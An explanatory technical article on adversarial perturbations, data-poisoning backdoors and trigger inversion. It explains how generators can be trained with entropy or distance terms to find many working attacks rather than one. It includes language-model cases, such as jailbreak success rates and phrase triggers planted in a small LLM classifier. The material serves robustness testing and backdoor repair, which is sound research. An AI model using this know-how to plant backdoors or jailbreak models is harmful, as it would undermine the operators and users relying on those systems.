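# Generating diverse adversarial inputs and backdoor triggers at different attack strengths

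## Background: adversarial inputs, backdoors and the search for a single attack

An adversarial input is an input altered to make a machine learning model give a wrong or forbidden output. For example, adding faint noise to a photograph of a dog can make an image classifier label it a wolf. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model during training, which makes the model give an output of the attacker's choice whenever a certain pattern or phrase, called the trigger, is present. Researchers use search algorithms to find both weaknesses, sometimes to attack a model and sometimes to test or repair it. The early algorithms mostly return a single altered image or reconstructed trigger per run. A vulnerable model usually has many more, and later work tries to recover the whole range, first for image classifiers and then for language models.

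### Classifiers, perturbations and budgets

A classifier is a function $F$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$. It takes an input $x$, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one probability for each class. Its last step is the softmax function, which turns raw scores $s_1, \dots, s_M$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{s_j}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "stop sign", "speed limit" and "warning" become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier's label is the most probable class, here "stop sign".

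Training adjusts $\theta$ to make a loss $L$ small over a set of labelled examples. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0. An attacker can instead hold $\theta$ fixed and change the input to increase the loss.

The perturbation $\delta$ is the change added to the input, and the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ limits its size so that $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$. With $p = \infty$, no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$, while $p = 2$ limits the Euclidean length of the whole vector of changes. Results mean little without a sensible budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point to an earlier evaluation that reported 70% accuracy at $\varepsilon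 = 0.7$, on pixel values between 0 and 1. No classifier could really have been robust at that budget, because an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same flat grey.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The standard way to find a perturbation is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point inside the budget and repeats two moves. It takes a step of size $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and if the step has left the permitted region it goes back to the nearest point inside (the projection, $\Pi_\varepsilon$). For $p = \infty$ the update is

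$$\delta^{(k)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(\delta^{(k-1)} + \eta \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(F(x + \delta^{(k-1)}), y)\big)\Big)$$

where $y$ is the correct label. Each pixel moves up or down by $\eta$, and the projection clips its total change to between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. A cheaper attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes just one step of size $\varepsilon$.

PGD's result depends on its starting point, so attackers run it from several random points and keep the strongest result. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) explains that these random restarts explore more of the input space, which helps especially against models trained for robustness. Mądry and colleagues found that one such model, a classifier of handwritten digits, was 91.8% accurate against a 100-step attack with one start and 89.3% accurate with 20 starts.

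They also used restarts to map the perturbations that PGD finds. From 100,000 random starts around each of several images, the final loss values clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, but the end points were about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, at angles close to 90 degrees. One image therefore has a great many perturbations that are nearly equal in strength but otherwise have little in common, and a search that keeps only the strongest discards others that are only slightly weaker.

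A failed search also does not prove that a model is safe. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) found that robustness estimates for a family of defences that use randomly chosen classifiers were too optimistic because of how evaluators had adapted PGD to them.

Adversarial training uses the attack as part of the cure. Mądry and colleagues state it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L\big(F_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

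The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the perturbation that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed images. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images, replaces the images with their attacked versions, keeps the correct labels and updates $\theta$. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the resulting network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% of images under a 20-step attack with $\varepsilon = 8$ on a scale of 0 to 255. This was a marked advance in 2017, though the researchers called it far from satisfactory.

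Robustness depends a good deal on the choice of inner attack. When the same team trained networks at large budgets against the one-step method, the attack produced such a restricted set of examples that the networks overfitted to them and had no robustness against PGD. This shows that a model can learn to resist one narrow kind of attack without becoming more robust to another, but it does not isolate the effect of variety, because the one-step method is also a weaker attack.

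### One perturbation for many images

PGD computes a fresh perturbation for every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked instead for one change $v$ that works on most of them. It has to satisfy two conditions:

$$\|v\|_p \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{x}\big[\text{label}(x+v) \ne \text{label}(x)\big] \ge \beta$$

Here $\beta$ is the success threshold, the lowest score at which a candidate counts as working. The algorithm goes through a sample of images one at a time. Whenever the current $v$ fails on an image, the algorithm adds to $v$ the smallest change that pushes that image across the classifier's decision boundary, then projects $v$ back inside the budget. It stops once the share of fooled images passes $\beta$.

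For each of six well-known networks, a single perturbation that changed no pixel value by more than 10 altered the label of between 77.8% and 93.7% of 50,000 validation images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Each network also had more than one such perturbation. When the researchers shuffled the sample into five different orders, they got five different perturbations for the same network. The normalised inner products between these were at most 0.1, meaning they pointed in almost unrelated directions.

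### Planted weaknesses

Nobody put those weaknesses there on purpose. With a backdoor somebody did. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed how an attacker who controls training can plant one by poisoning the data. The attacker chooses a trigger $t$, a target class $c$, a rule $\text{Apply}(x,t)$ for putting the trigger on an input, and a poison rate $r$, the share of examples to corrupt. Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, write the resulting training loss with two cases:

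$$\text{loss} = \sum_{(x,y)\in \mathcal{D}} \begin{cases} L\big(F(\text{Apply}(x,t)),\, c\big) & \text{with probability } r \\ L\big(F(x),\, y\big) & \text{with probability } 1-r \end{cases}$$

The first case trains the model to follow the hidden rule, and the second preserves its normal behaviour. The poison rate can be small. Qiao and colleagues used a rate of 1%, with a trigger of three by three pixels.

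In one experiment, Gu and colleagues poisoned a detector of American traffic signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The detector then classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained without poisoning, so a buyer who tested it on ordinary data would have seen little sign of a problem. In text models, the trigger can be a phrase.

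Backdoors differ from ordinary adversarial weaknesses in origin, since an attacker plants a backdoor, while Gu and colleagues describe adversarial inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models". *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) adds that an adversarial perturbation fits one image while a trigger works on any. This second difference is less firm because universal perturbations also work across images, although *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) judges attacks that carry over between inputs and models to be less effective than backdoors. The difference in origin affects how a repair should be judged. Unlike an ordinary weakness, a backdoor has one original trigger, which the attacker knows and the defender does not. A repair that leaves this trigger working has failed, however many other triggers it disables.

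The usual measure of a trigger is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of eligible inputs on which it produces the intended output. For a backdoored classifier the eligible inputs are those that do not already belong to the target class. Writing $\mathcal{D}_{\neq c}$ for that set,

$$\text{ASR}(t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\neq c}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_{\neq c}} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{label}(\text{Apply}(x,t)) = c\big]$$

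For a test set of 1,000 images spread evenly over ten classes, the attack success rate (ASR) is measured on the 900 images outside the target class. A trigger that makes the model classify 855 of them as the target class has an ASR of 95%. If the 100 target-class images were included, a trigger with no effect would score 10% on a perfect classifier. Because the ASR is based on a count, a tiny change to a trigger usually doesn't change it, which leaves a gradient search with no direction to move in. Qiao and colleagues therefore use the softmax probability of the target class instead.

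### Trigger inversion: Neural Cleanse

Someone who receives a suspect model can try to reconstruct the trigger from it, which is called trigger inversion. Neural Cleanse, the best-known early method, is based on the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut. If a small sticker can make the model classify every image as $c$, then the smallest change that does this should be unusually small compared with the change needed for other classes.

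For each class in turn, Wang and colleagues optimise a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original image:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; L\big(F((1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta),\, c\big) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

The first term, computed over a set of clean images, rewards triggers that send these images to class $c$. The second penalises large masks. The algorithm adjusts the weight $\lambda$ as it runs so that the trigger still works on more than 99% of the images, and it produces one candidate trigger per class.

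An outlier test then compares the mask sizes. Each class's score is the distance of its mask size from the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. The constant 1.4826 suits normally distributed data. The test flags a class as infected if its mask is small and its score exceeds 2. All six backdoored models in the study scored above 3 and their clean counterparts scored below 2, although the test also wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,283 classes in a face recogniser.

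To repair the model, the researchers put the recovered trigger on a fifth of a small training sample, kept the correct labels, and trained for one more pass. For comparison, they also trained with the attacker's original trigger and with clean images only. The figures are the ASR of the original trigger.

| Model | Before repair | Recovered trigger | Original trigger | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
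| Handwritten digits | 99.90% | 0.57% | 0.29% | 93.37% |
| German traffic signs | 97.40% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 95.69% |
| YouTube faces | 97.20% | 6.70% | 0.0% | 95.10% |
| Public figures' faces | 97.03% | 6.09% | 1.41% | 93.30% |
| Trojan Square | 99.90% | 3.70% | 0.0% | 10.91% |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

In the first four models, which have BadNets-style backdoors, retraining on clean images alone barely helped, so most of the improvement came from the recovered trigger. The last two models were backdoored by a different attack, which builds its trigger around chosen neurons inside the network. Retraining them on clean images alone removed most or all of the backdoor, so their low figures are little evidence of the recovered trigger's quality. That trigger looked quite unlike the original, appeared elsewhere in the image and was less than a fifth of its size.

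Wang, Mei and colleagues argue in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that existing inversion methods fail to detect triggers such as a change in an image's style, because they assume the trigger is a fixed pattern of pixels.

A more basic difficulty arises when several triggers lead to the same class. Wang and colleagues planted nine in one traffic-sign model, all white squares of the same size, at the corners, the edges and the centre. A single run found and removed only one. Three rounds of inversion and retraining brought the attack success rate of all nine below 5%, which suggests that repeating the search can make up for finding only one trigger at a time. But the experimenters knew the nine triggers and could measure each one, which a real defender cannot do. Qiao and colleagues found that repeated inversions can return very different results even when only one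 trigger has been planted.

Repeated retraining worked less well against universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained a network on a pool of ten, and the share of images on which a newly computed perturbation fooled it fell from 93.7% to 76.2%. After a second round with ten new perturbations, the share rose to 80.0%.

### Generators and mode collapse

One can train a network to produce candidates instead of running a search many times. Such a network, called a generator $G$, turns a vector of random noise $z$ into a sample $G(z)$. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained an image generator against a second network, which learned to tell generated images from real ones. After training, each new sample takes only a new draw of $z$ and a single pass through $G$.

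A generator that produces triggers or perturbations instead of images can be used to search for attacks. A face generator can learn from real faces, but a defender has no collection of valid triggers to use as training data. The training signal has to come from the model under test, which can score each candidate the generator produces.

Generators are also prone to mode collapse, in which many different values of $z$ produce the same output. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common. For example, a generator of photographs may produce images that share the same colours and textures, or several views of the same dog. The risk is greater in a search for attacks, because a generator rewarded only for success can keep producing one strong attack without reducing its reward. A thousand samples from such a generator may look like a thorough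 search but contain only slight variations of a single attack.

A search that returns only one attack can miss others. That may not matter to an attacker who needs only one way in, but a defender has to disable a trigger that the search may never have come near, and a tester has to judge a model by the failures the search happened to find.

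## The set of working attacks and three meanings of attack strength

Whether a search has missed anything depends on what there was to find. Write $S(t)$ for the success score of a candidate $t$. For a trigger or a universal perturbation, this is the attack success rate. For a perturbation made for one image, it can be the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class. The working set contains every candidate with a score of at least $\beta$ and a size of at most $\varepsilon$:

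$$W(\beta,\varepsilon)=\{\,t : S(t)\ge\beta \ \text{ and } \ \|t\|\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

Raising $\beta$ can only remove candidates, because anything that passes a strict test also passes a lenient one. Raising $\varepsilon$ can only add them. For $\beta' > \beta$ and $\varepsilon' > \varepsilon$,

$$W(\beta',\varepsilon)\subseteq W(\beta,\varepsilon)\subseteq W(\beta,\varepsilon')$$

This nesting holds for every model, but it doesn't determine how large the working set is, whether it forms one piece or several, or how similar its members are.

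### A nine-pixel example

In an invented example, a trigger is a patch of three by three pixels, each black or white, so there are $2^9 = 512$ possible patterns, few enough to enumerate. The attacker planted a white diagonal on a black background. The success rate of any other pattern depends only on how many of its pixels differ from the planted one.

| Pixels that differ | Number of patterns | Success rate | Patterns with at least this success rate | Average random tests to find one |
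|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 256.5 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.75 | 10 | 46.6 |
| 2 | 36 | 0.5 | 46 | 10.9 |
| 3 | 84 | 0.25 | 130 | 3.9 |
| 4 or more | 382 | 0 | 512 | 1 |

With no limit on size, the working sets for thresholds of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 hold 1, 10, 46 and 130 patterns. The last column assumes a tester who tries patterns in random order without repeating any.

We can add a budget $\varepsilon$ that limits a pattern's size, measured by its number of white pixels. The original pattern has three. At $\beta = 0.75$ and $\varepsilon = 3$, the working set shrinks from ten patterns to four, because the other six have four white pixels each. The remaining four are the original and the three patterns that turn one of its white pixels black. At $\varepsilon = 2$, the original is also excluded and only those three patterns remain. A tester who sets the budget too low can therefore rule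 out the planted trigger and still find others that work on three inputs out of four.

### Success, size and effort

A "strong" attack can mean one that succeeds often, one that makes a large change to the input, or one that searches for a long time. The success rate and the perturbation budget define the set of working attacks. Search effort, counted in steps, restarts or queries, affects only how much of that set a search finds.

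In the example, 512 tests cover every possible pattern, but real triggers have too many patterns to test them all. A colour patch of the same size has 27 values with 256 levels each, which gives about $10^{65}$ patterns. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains that researchers can usually only approximate the worst case within a budget, because computing it exactly would take too long.

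In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) ran 15 attacks on 16 image classifiers and plotted accuracy separately against the perturbation budget and against effort, measured in iterations or queries. They give the example of two classifiers that an attack reduces to zero accuracy, one after 10 iterations and the other after 100. The second is harder to attack, although its worst case is the same. They also found that the more robust of two defences at one budget or iteration count could be the less robust at another, so a comparison at a single setting can mislead.

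Extra effort does not always find more adversarial inputs. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports that more iterations or queries made almost no difference to black-box attacks, which work without access to a model's internals, against an adversarially trained classifier. Such a plateau can mean that little is left to find or that the search is stuck. Some defences distort the gradients that an attack follows, and Carlini and colleagues point out that the attack may then fail even though as many adversarial perturbations exist as before.

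With language models, the effort a search takes varies even more. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) borrowed the idea of a "work factor" from computer security, where it refers to the effort an attacker needs to break a system. They measured it in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation. Against the base version of Tulu 3, an open language model, three kinds of attack all reached a 100% success rate within ten steps. However, to reach 50%, an attack guided by gradients took an average of 59.3 trillion operations per request, while one using ready-made templates took 9.2 trillion.

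In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Menon and Cheng (2026) instead combine effort and success in one score, because every extra query gives a system's operator another chance to notice the attack. They subtract up to 0.2 from each success, depending on the square of the share of the query limit used. For one attack, which repeatedly rewrites its prompt, the adjusted rate was exactly four fifths of the ordinary rate on all three models tested (48% instead of 60% on one model, for example). This is the largest penalty the formula allows, so the new score added no information for this attack. Any such score also depends on how heavily its designers penalise effort, which is a reason to report effort and success separately.

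The success rate is an average, so it doesn't show which inputs a trigger works on. Two triggers that each work on half of all inputs might work on the same half or on opposite halves. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran one attack on the language model Mistral-7B with three different templates and 100 harmful requests. The best template succeeded on 69% of the requests, so a working set with a threshold of 0.7 would have left out all three, even though 88% of the requests succeeded with at least one of them.

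### One planted trigger, many that work

Qiao and colleagues ran trigger inversion repeatedly on one CIFAR-10 classifier, using a different random seed each time. The recovered triggers varied, but they formed one large, continuous set of working triggers in the space of pixel values. Many had a higher attack success rate than the original trigger. Qiao and colleagues call the full range of triggers that influence a model its valid trigger distribution, in which stronger triggers have more weight.

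Many triggers beat the original, but by less than eight percentage points, because the original triggers in their experiments already had success rates between 92.3% and 99.8%. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, found a wider gap in a five-class ImageNet model whose original trigger worked on 72.6% of images. They looked through adversarial images for suspicious patches of colour, cut these out and used them as triggers. The best one worked on 89.2% of images and looked nothing like the original. Triggers produced by Qiao and colleagues' method reached only 43.6% on the same model, so an automatic search can miss strong triggers that a person finds by eye.

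*Isolate Trigger* (2025) notes that inversion methods often return a trigger that looks little like the original, even when they identify the right target class.

### Why a model generalises its trigger

Ordinary poisoning adds no near misses to the training data, such as inputs with a slightly altered trigger and the correct label. The training loss therefore does not determine how much the trigger can change before it stops working, and the trained network usually responds to a range of similar patterns.

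Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2023) measured that range in *Gradient Shaping* using the "trigger effective radius", the smallest change to the trigger's pixels that alters the model's prediction, averaged over many images. They found that backdoored models often tolerated more noise on the trigger than on the features used for their normal task, and they attribute this to the simple trigger shapes that most attackers use. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers, Neural Cleanse generally detected backdoors with a larger radius more easily, since a gradient search is more likely to find a larger region of working triggers.

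However, Zhu and colleagues also showed that an attacker can shrink the radius by changing the training data, while the original trigger keeps working, so a small set of working triggers does not necessarily mean the backdoor is weak.

Closeness in pixels explains only part of the effect. A network turns each image into an internal representation, a long list of numbers, before it chooses a class. In *Lilith*, Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) argue that a backdoor carries over to an unseen trigger, even one that looks different from the original, when both triggers move images to nearly the same region of this internal space. Their experiments support this, but their mathematical guarantee applies only if the images carrying the original trigger form a compact group well inside the target class, and they accept that poisoning does not always produce such a group.

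Backdoors also generalise poorly to some small changes in the trigger. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with a black and grey square always in the same corner. Moving the square by two or three pixels at test time cut its success rate from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the grey pixels also weakened the trigger sharply, but brightening them had no effect. The working set around this trigger was thus lopsided, unlike the one in the nine-pixel example, where every pixel counts equally.

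The model is probably sensitive to the trigger's position because the trigger appeared in only one place in the training data. Qiao and colleagues put theirs at random positions during training.

### Three hard cases

The nine-pixel example has a single cluster of working patterns around the original. But for one of Qiao and colleagues' real triggers, a three-by-three checkerboard, the plot of recovered triggers showed two separate groups, with a few transitional patterns between them. The backdoored model responded to both the original checkerboard and its inverse, with black and white pixels swapped.

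Under the invented scoring rule, the inverse would score zero, because all nine of its pixels differ from the original. Suppose instead that a pattern's score depends on its distance from the closer of the two checkerboards. The working sets then double, to 2, 20, 92 and 260 patterns. Even at the lowest threshold, the two clusters are separate, because any route between them passes through patterns that differ from the original in four and then five pixels, which score zero. A search that changes one pixel at a time and accepts only working patterns would never leave the cluster where it started. To reach the other cluster, it would need a new starting point, a larger step or a threshold low enough to accept the patterns in between.

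Triggers that differ for each input cause a more basic problem. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) trained a generator to produce a separate trigger for every image. On CIFAR-10, an image's own trigger produced the target class 99.3% of the time. With a trigger made for a different image, the model still gave the correct label 88.2% of the time. A typical pattern from this generator would therefore succeed on at most roughly 12% of images if it were applied to all of them. The working set of fixed patterns could be empty at $\beta = 0.5$ even though the backdoor almost always works when each image gets its own trigger.

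The definition still applies if a candidate is a rule for turning an image into a trigger and $S$ is the share of images on which the rule works. But there are far more possible rules than patterns, and a method that looks for one fixed pattern searches the wrong space.

With text, it is hard to decide which triggers are near each other. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) planted a backdoor in a small language model trained to flag malicious prompts. The trigger was a phrase citing one section of one RFC, a numbered internet standards document. With 50 poisoned examples, citations of other RFCs activated the backdoor on 96% of test prompts on average, while citations of other technical authorities in the same format activated it on 17%. The model had learned to respond to "RFC" followed by a number rather than to the general form of a citation.

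Another base model trained with the same kind of trigger instead responded to almost any opening phrase that began with the word "per", including a meaningless one. Phrases that began this way worked 90% of the time on average, and others worked 5% of the time. The distance between two phrases can therefore differ greatly from one model to another.

The range of working phrases also grew with the amount of poisoning. In the first model, 20 poisoned examples gave success rates of 53% for the original phrase and 26% for similar citations of other RFCs. With 25 examples the rates were 100% and 92%.

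Neither spelling nor meaning reliably measures how far a phrase is from the planted trigger. In *TIJO* (2023), trigger inversion on models that answer questions about pictures usually recovered the planted word. When it failed, the result was sometimes a variant spelling ("ladders" for "ladder"), sometimes a near-synonym ("horrifying" for "terrifying") and sometimes an unrelated word ("nasa" for "stool"). *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger set off backdoored language models. A tester can measure any phrase's success rate and limit its length, but has no general way to list the phrases most likely to work.

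### From success rates to probabilities

The working set only separates candidates that pass from candidates that fail. The valid trigger distribution also gives each trigger a probability density $f(t)$, and for this Qiao and colleagues need a further assumption. They suppose that

$$S(t) = g\big(f(t)\big)$$

where $g$ is a strictly increasing function. A trigger with a higher success rate must then have a higher density, and two triggers with equal success rates must have equal densities.

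It is unclear what this density describes, since nobody draws triggers at random from a backdoored model and the attacker used only one. Qiao and colleagues write that $g$ "can be arbitrarily decided", so the success rates alone do not determine the distribution. In the nine-pixel example, if density is proportional to the success rate, the original pattern has a probability of 2.1% and the 84 weakest working patterns together have 44.9%. If density is proportional to the square of the success rate, the figures become 4.9% and 25.8%. Both choices satisfy the assumption and give the same working sets.

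The density also doesn't show which trigger an attacker is likely to have planted. Attackers may prefer patterns that are easy to print or hard to notice, whatever their success rate. Many of the recovered triggers were stronger than the original, so the assumed density is higher for them than for the trigger that was actually used.

A reviewer of the paper by Qiao and colleagues called the assumption "somewhat idealistic" but thought it held reasonably well for backdoor triggers. The reviewer also worried that the approach might not extend to much larger sets of possible triggers.

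Qiao and colleagues' search uses the average softmax probability of the target class as a proxy for the success rate, but the two can differ. A trigger that gives the target class a probability of 0.51 on every image has a success rate of 100% and an average probability of 0.51. A trigger that gives it 0.99 on half the images and zero on the rest has a success rate of only 50%, but almost the same average probability, 0.495. A threshold of 0.9 on the average probability is therefore not the same as a success rate of 90%.

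These problems matter less for repair than for describing the distribution. A defender needs triggers varied enough to include the original or something close to it, and a threshold low enough not to exclude it, but doesn't need exact densities. Qiao and colleagues therefore leave $g$ undefined in their practical method, which trains a separate generator for each of several success thresholds.

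## Two ways to ask for variety: entropy and distance

A generator is unlikely to produce a wide range of triggers or perturbations unless its training rewards variety. Training can reward entropy, which measures how widely the generator spreads its probability over the possible outputs, or distance, which measures how far apart the outputs in a batch are. Either term is usually combined with a reward for attack success. One generator can be more varied than another by entropy but less varied by distance.

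### Why success alone leads to collapse

Suppose a generator produces each candidate $t$ with probability $p(t)$, and training rewards only its average success score. That average can never exceed the best single score:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim p}[S(t)] = \sum_t p(t)\,S(t) \;\le\; \max_t S(t)$$

The two sides are equal only if every candidate the generator produces has the top score. In the nine-pixel example, only the planted pattern has a success rate of 1, so a generator that always produces it gets the full reward. A generator that draws evenly from the 46 patterns with a success rate of at least 0.5 gets only 0.56. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, apply this inequality to the perturbations of a single image. The best distribution shrinks to one point, so they add an entropy term before using the distribution for adversarial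 training.

If several candidates share the top score, the average score doesn't depend on how probability is divided among them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) makes this point about pass/fail rewards. A generator that always produces the same working output scores exactly as well as one that produces every working output, so the reward neither discourages variety nor helps to preserve it.

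Gradient training then tends to wear the variety away. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study a simple learner that holds one adjustable number per outcome, turns these numbers into probabilities with a softmax, and follows the gradient of the average reward. For any two outcomes $i$ and $j$, they find

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

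where $t$ here stands for training time and the advantage $a_i$ is the reward of outcome $i$ minus the current average. Each advantage is weighted by the outcome's own probability. If two outcomes have the same above-average reward, the likelier one therefore pulls further ahead.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable, which is a little too strong for outcomes with equal rewards. As failing outcomes become rarer, the average reward approaches the top score, the advantages shrink and the drift slows. If all outcomes have the same reward, the equation gives no drift, although random sampling can still change their relative probabilities.

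Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the probability of its outcome, so that rare successes count for more. Training can then settle on a distribution where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. In a test on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, a standard method put most of its probability on one region, even with an entropy term, while their method covered all four. However, they estimate each probability by counting how often an outcome appears in a batch. That would not help with triggers that have continuous pixel values, because no two samples would be identical.

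The problem also affects large generators. *DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that image generators trained with a common reinforcement learning method drift towards similar faces and camera angles.

### Adding an entropy term

The entropy of a distribution over a finite set of candidates is

$$H(p) = -\sum_t p(t)\log p(t)$$

Entropy is zero if the generator has only one output, and largest if every candidate is equally likely. Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits, so an even draw from 46 patterns has $\log_2 46 \approx 5.5$ bits. Natural logarithms give nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

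The new objective adds entropy to the average score, with a weight $\lambda$ that sets how much success is worth giving up for more variety:

$$\max_p\; \sum_t p(t)\,S(t) + \lambda H(p) \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_t p(t) = 1$$

To solve it, attach a multiplier $\nu$ to the constraint, differentiate with respect to $p(t)$ and set the result to zero:

$$S(t) - \lambda\big(\log p(t) + 1\big) + \nu = 0$$

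So $\log p(t)$ equals $S(t)/\lambda$ plus a constant that is the same for every candidate. Taking exponentials and making the probabilities sum to 1 gives

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{S(t)/\lambda}}{\sum_{u} e^{S(u)/\lambda}}$$

This is the softmax function again, with each score divided by $\lambda$. It is the only optimum, because the objective is strictly concave.

The result is much older than its use in generators. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) recounts that physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and that Ziebart derived it for reinforcement learning in 2010. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) uses the same steps for a more general objective that penalises a model for moving away from a reference distribution. An entropy bonus is the special case in which the reference gives every candidate the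 same probability.

The effect of $\lambda$ is easy to work out for the nine-pixel patterns.

| Weight λ | Probability of the planted pattern | Probability of a pattern that never works | Average success | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 94.1% | below 0.1% | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 48.9% | 0.8% | 0.82 | 3.6 |
| 0.2 | 9.0% | 23.2% | 0.44 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 66.9% | 0.13 | 9.0 |
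| Towards infinity | 0.2% | 74.6% | 0.09 | 9 |

As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the generator produces only the top-scoring pattern, or an even mixture of the top patterns if there is a tie. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, it draws evenly from all 512 patterns, regardless of score. *Prescribed Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) describes the same limit for image generators, where an infinite weight makes the output independent of the training data.

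The useful range of $\lambda$ is narrow. At $\lambda = 0.05$ the generator has nearly collapsed, and at 0.2 almost a quarter of its outputs never work, because failing patterns far outnumber strong ones. The imbalance is much greater with realistic triggers. If one candidate in $10^{20}$ scored 1 and the rest scored 0, $\lambda$ would have to be below about 0.022 for at least half of the outputs to work.

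The formula gives every candidate a positive probability, but this offers little practical protection against collapse. At $\lambda = 0.05$, a tester who drew 20 samples would expect about 19 copies of the planted pattern, even though all 512 patterns have a positive probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which adds entropy and a reference penalty to an adversarially trained generator, takes the positive probabilities as proof that the generator "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution", which is true only in a literal sense.

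Changing the score works better than adjusting $\lambda$. If patterns with a success rate of at least 0.5 score 1 and all others score 0, the optimum gives all 46 patterns that score 1 the same probability. At $\lambda = 0.1$, they account for 99.95% of the outputs, with an entropy of 5.5 bits instead of 3.6. Since a pass-or-fail score has no useful gradient, Qiao and colleagues approximate it with a hinge loss, which gives a trigger no extra reward for scoring above the threshold.

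This assumes that the generator can represent the best distribution. Dymetman tested what happens when it can't, using sequences of three symbols from a three-symbol alphabet. A sequence was valid if its first and last symbols matched, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The generator chose each symbol based only on the one before it, so it had no access to the first symbol when choosing the third. Its training penalized moving away from a fairly even starting distribution.

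As the weight on that penalty fell, the generator's entropy dropped from about 3.1 nats to 0.04, compared with about 2.0 for the ideal distribution. At a weight of 0.1, it produced one sequence 97% of the time. A generator of this kind can easily repeat one valid sequence but cannot produce all nine in the right proportions. Other settings of the same generator came much closer to the ideal but did not score best on the objective. Dymetman also found that a generator that could represent the ideal distribution exactly could still collapse at low weights, because the reward for validity was so steep early in training.

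### Estimating entropy with a second network

The entropy formula requires $p(t)$, which a neural generator does not provide. Computing the probability of one trigger would mean finding every noise vector that produces it. Dong and colleagues avoid this by drawing perturbations from a reshaped Gaussian distribution, whose density they can write down, but that choice restricts the forms the distribution can take.

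For an ordinary image generator, the density may not exist. If ten noise values determine 150,000 pixel values, the outputs lie on a thin sheet that has no volume in the space of possible images. *Deep Probabilistic Graphical Modeling* (2021) therefore describes the entropy of generative adversarial networks (GANs) as "not well-defined" and rules out maximising it directly. Training needs only the gradient of the entropy, not its value, and *Gradient Estimators for Implicit Models* (2017) estimates that gradient for a generator whose density is unknown.

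Qiao and colleagues take a different route, using the mutual information between the generator's noise $Z$ and its output $X$:

$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X\mid Z)$$

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the noise reduces uncertainty about the output. The last term, the conditional entropy, is the uncertainty that remains. If the outputs are discrete, like the nine-pixel patterns, and the generator adds no further randomness, the noise determines the output completely. The conditional entropy is then zero, and the mutual information equals the output entropy.

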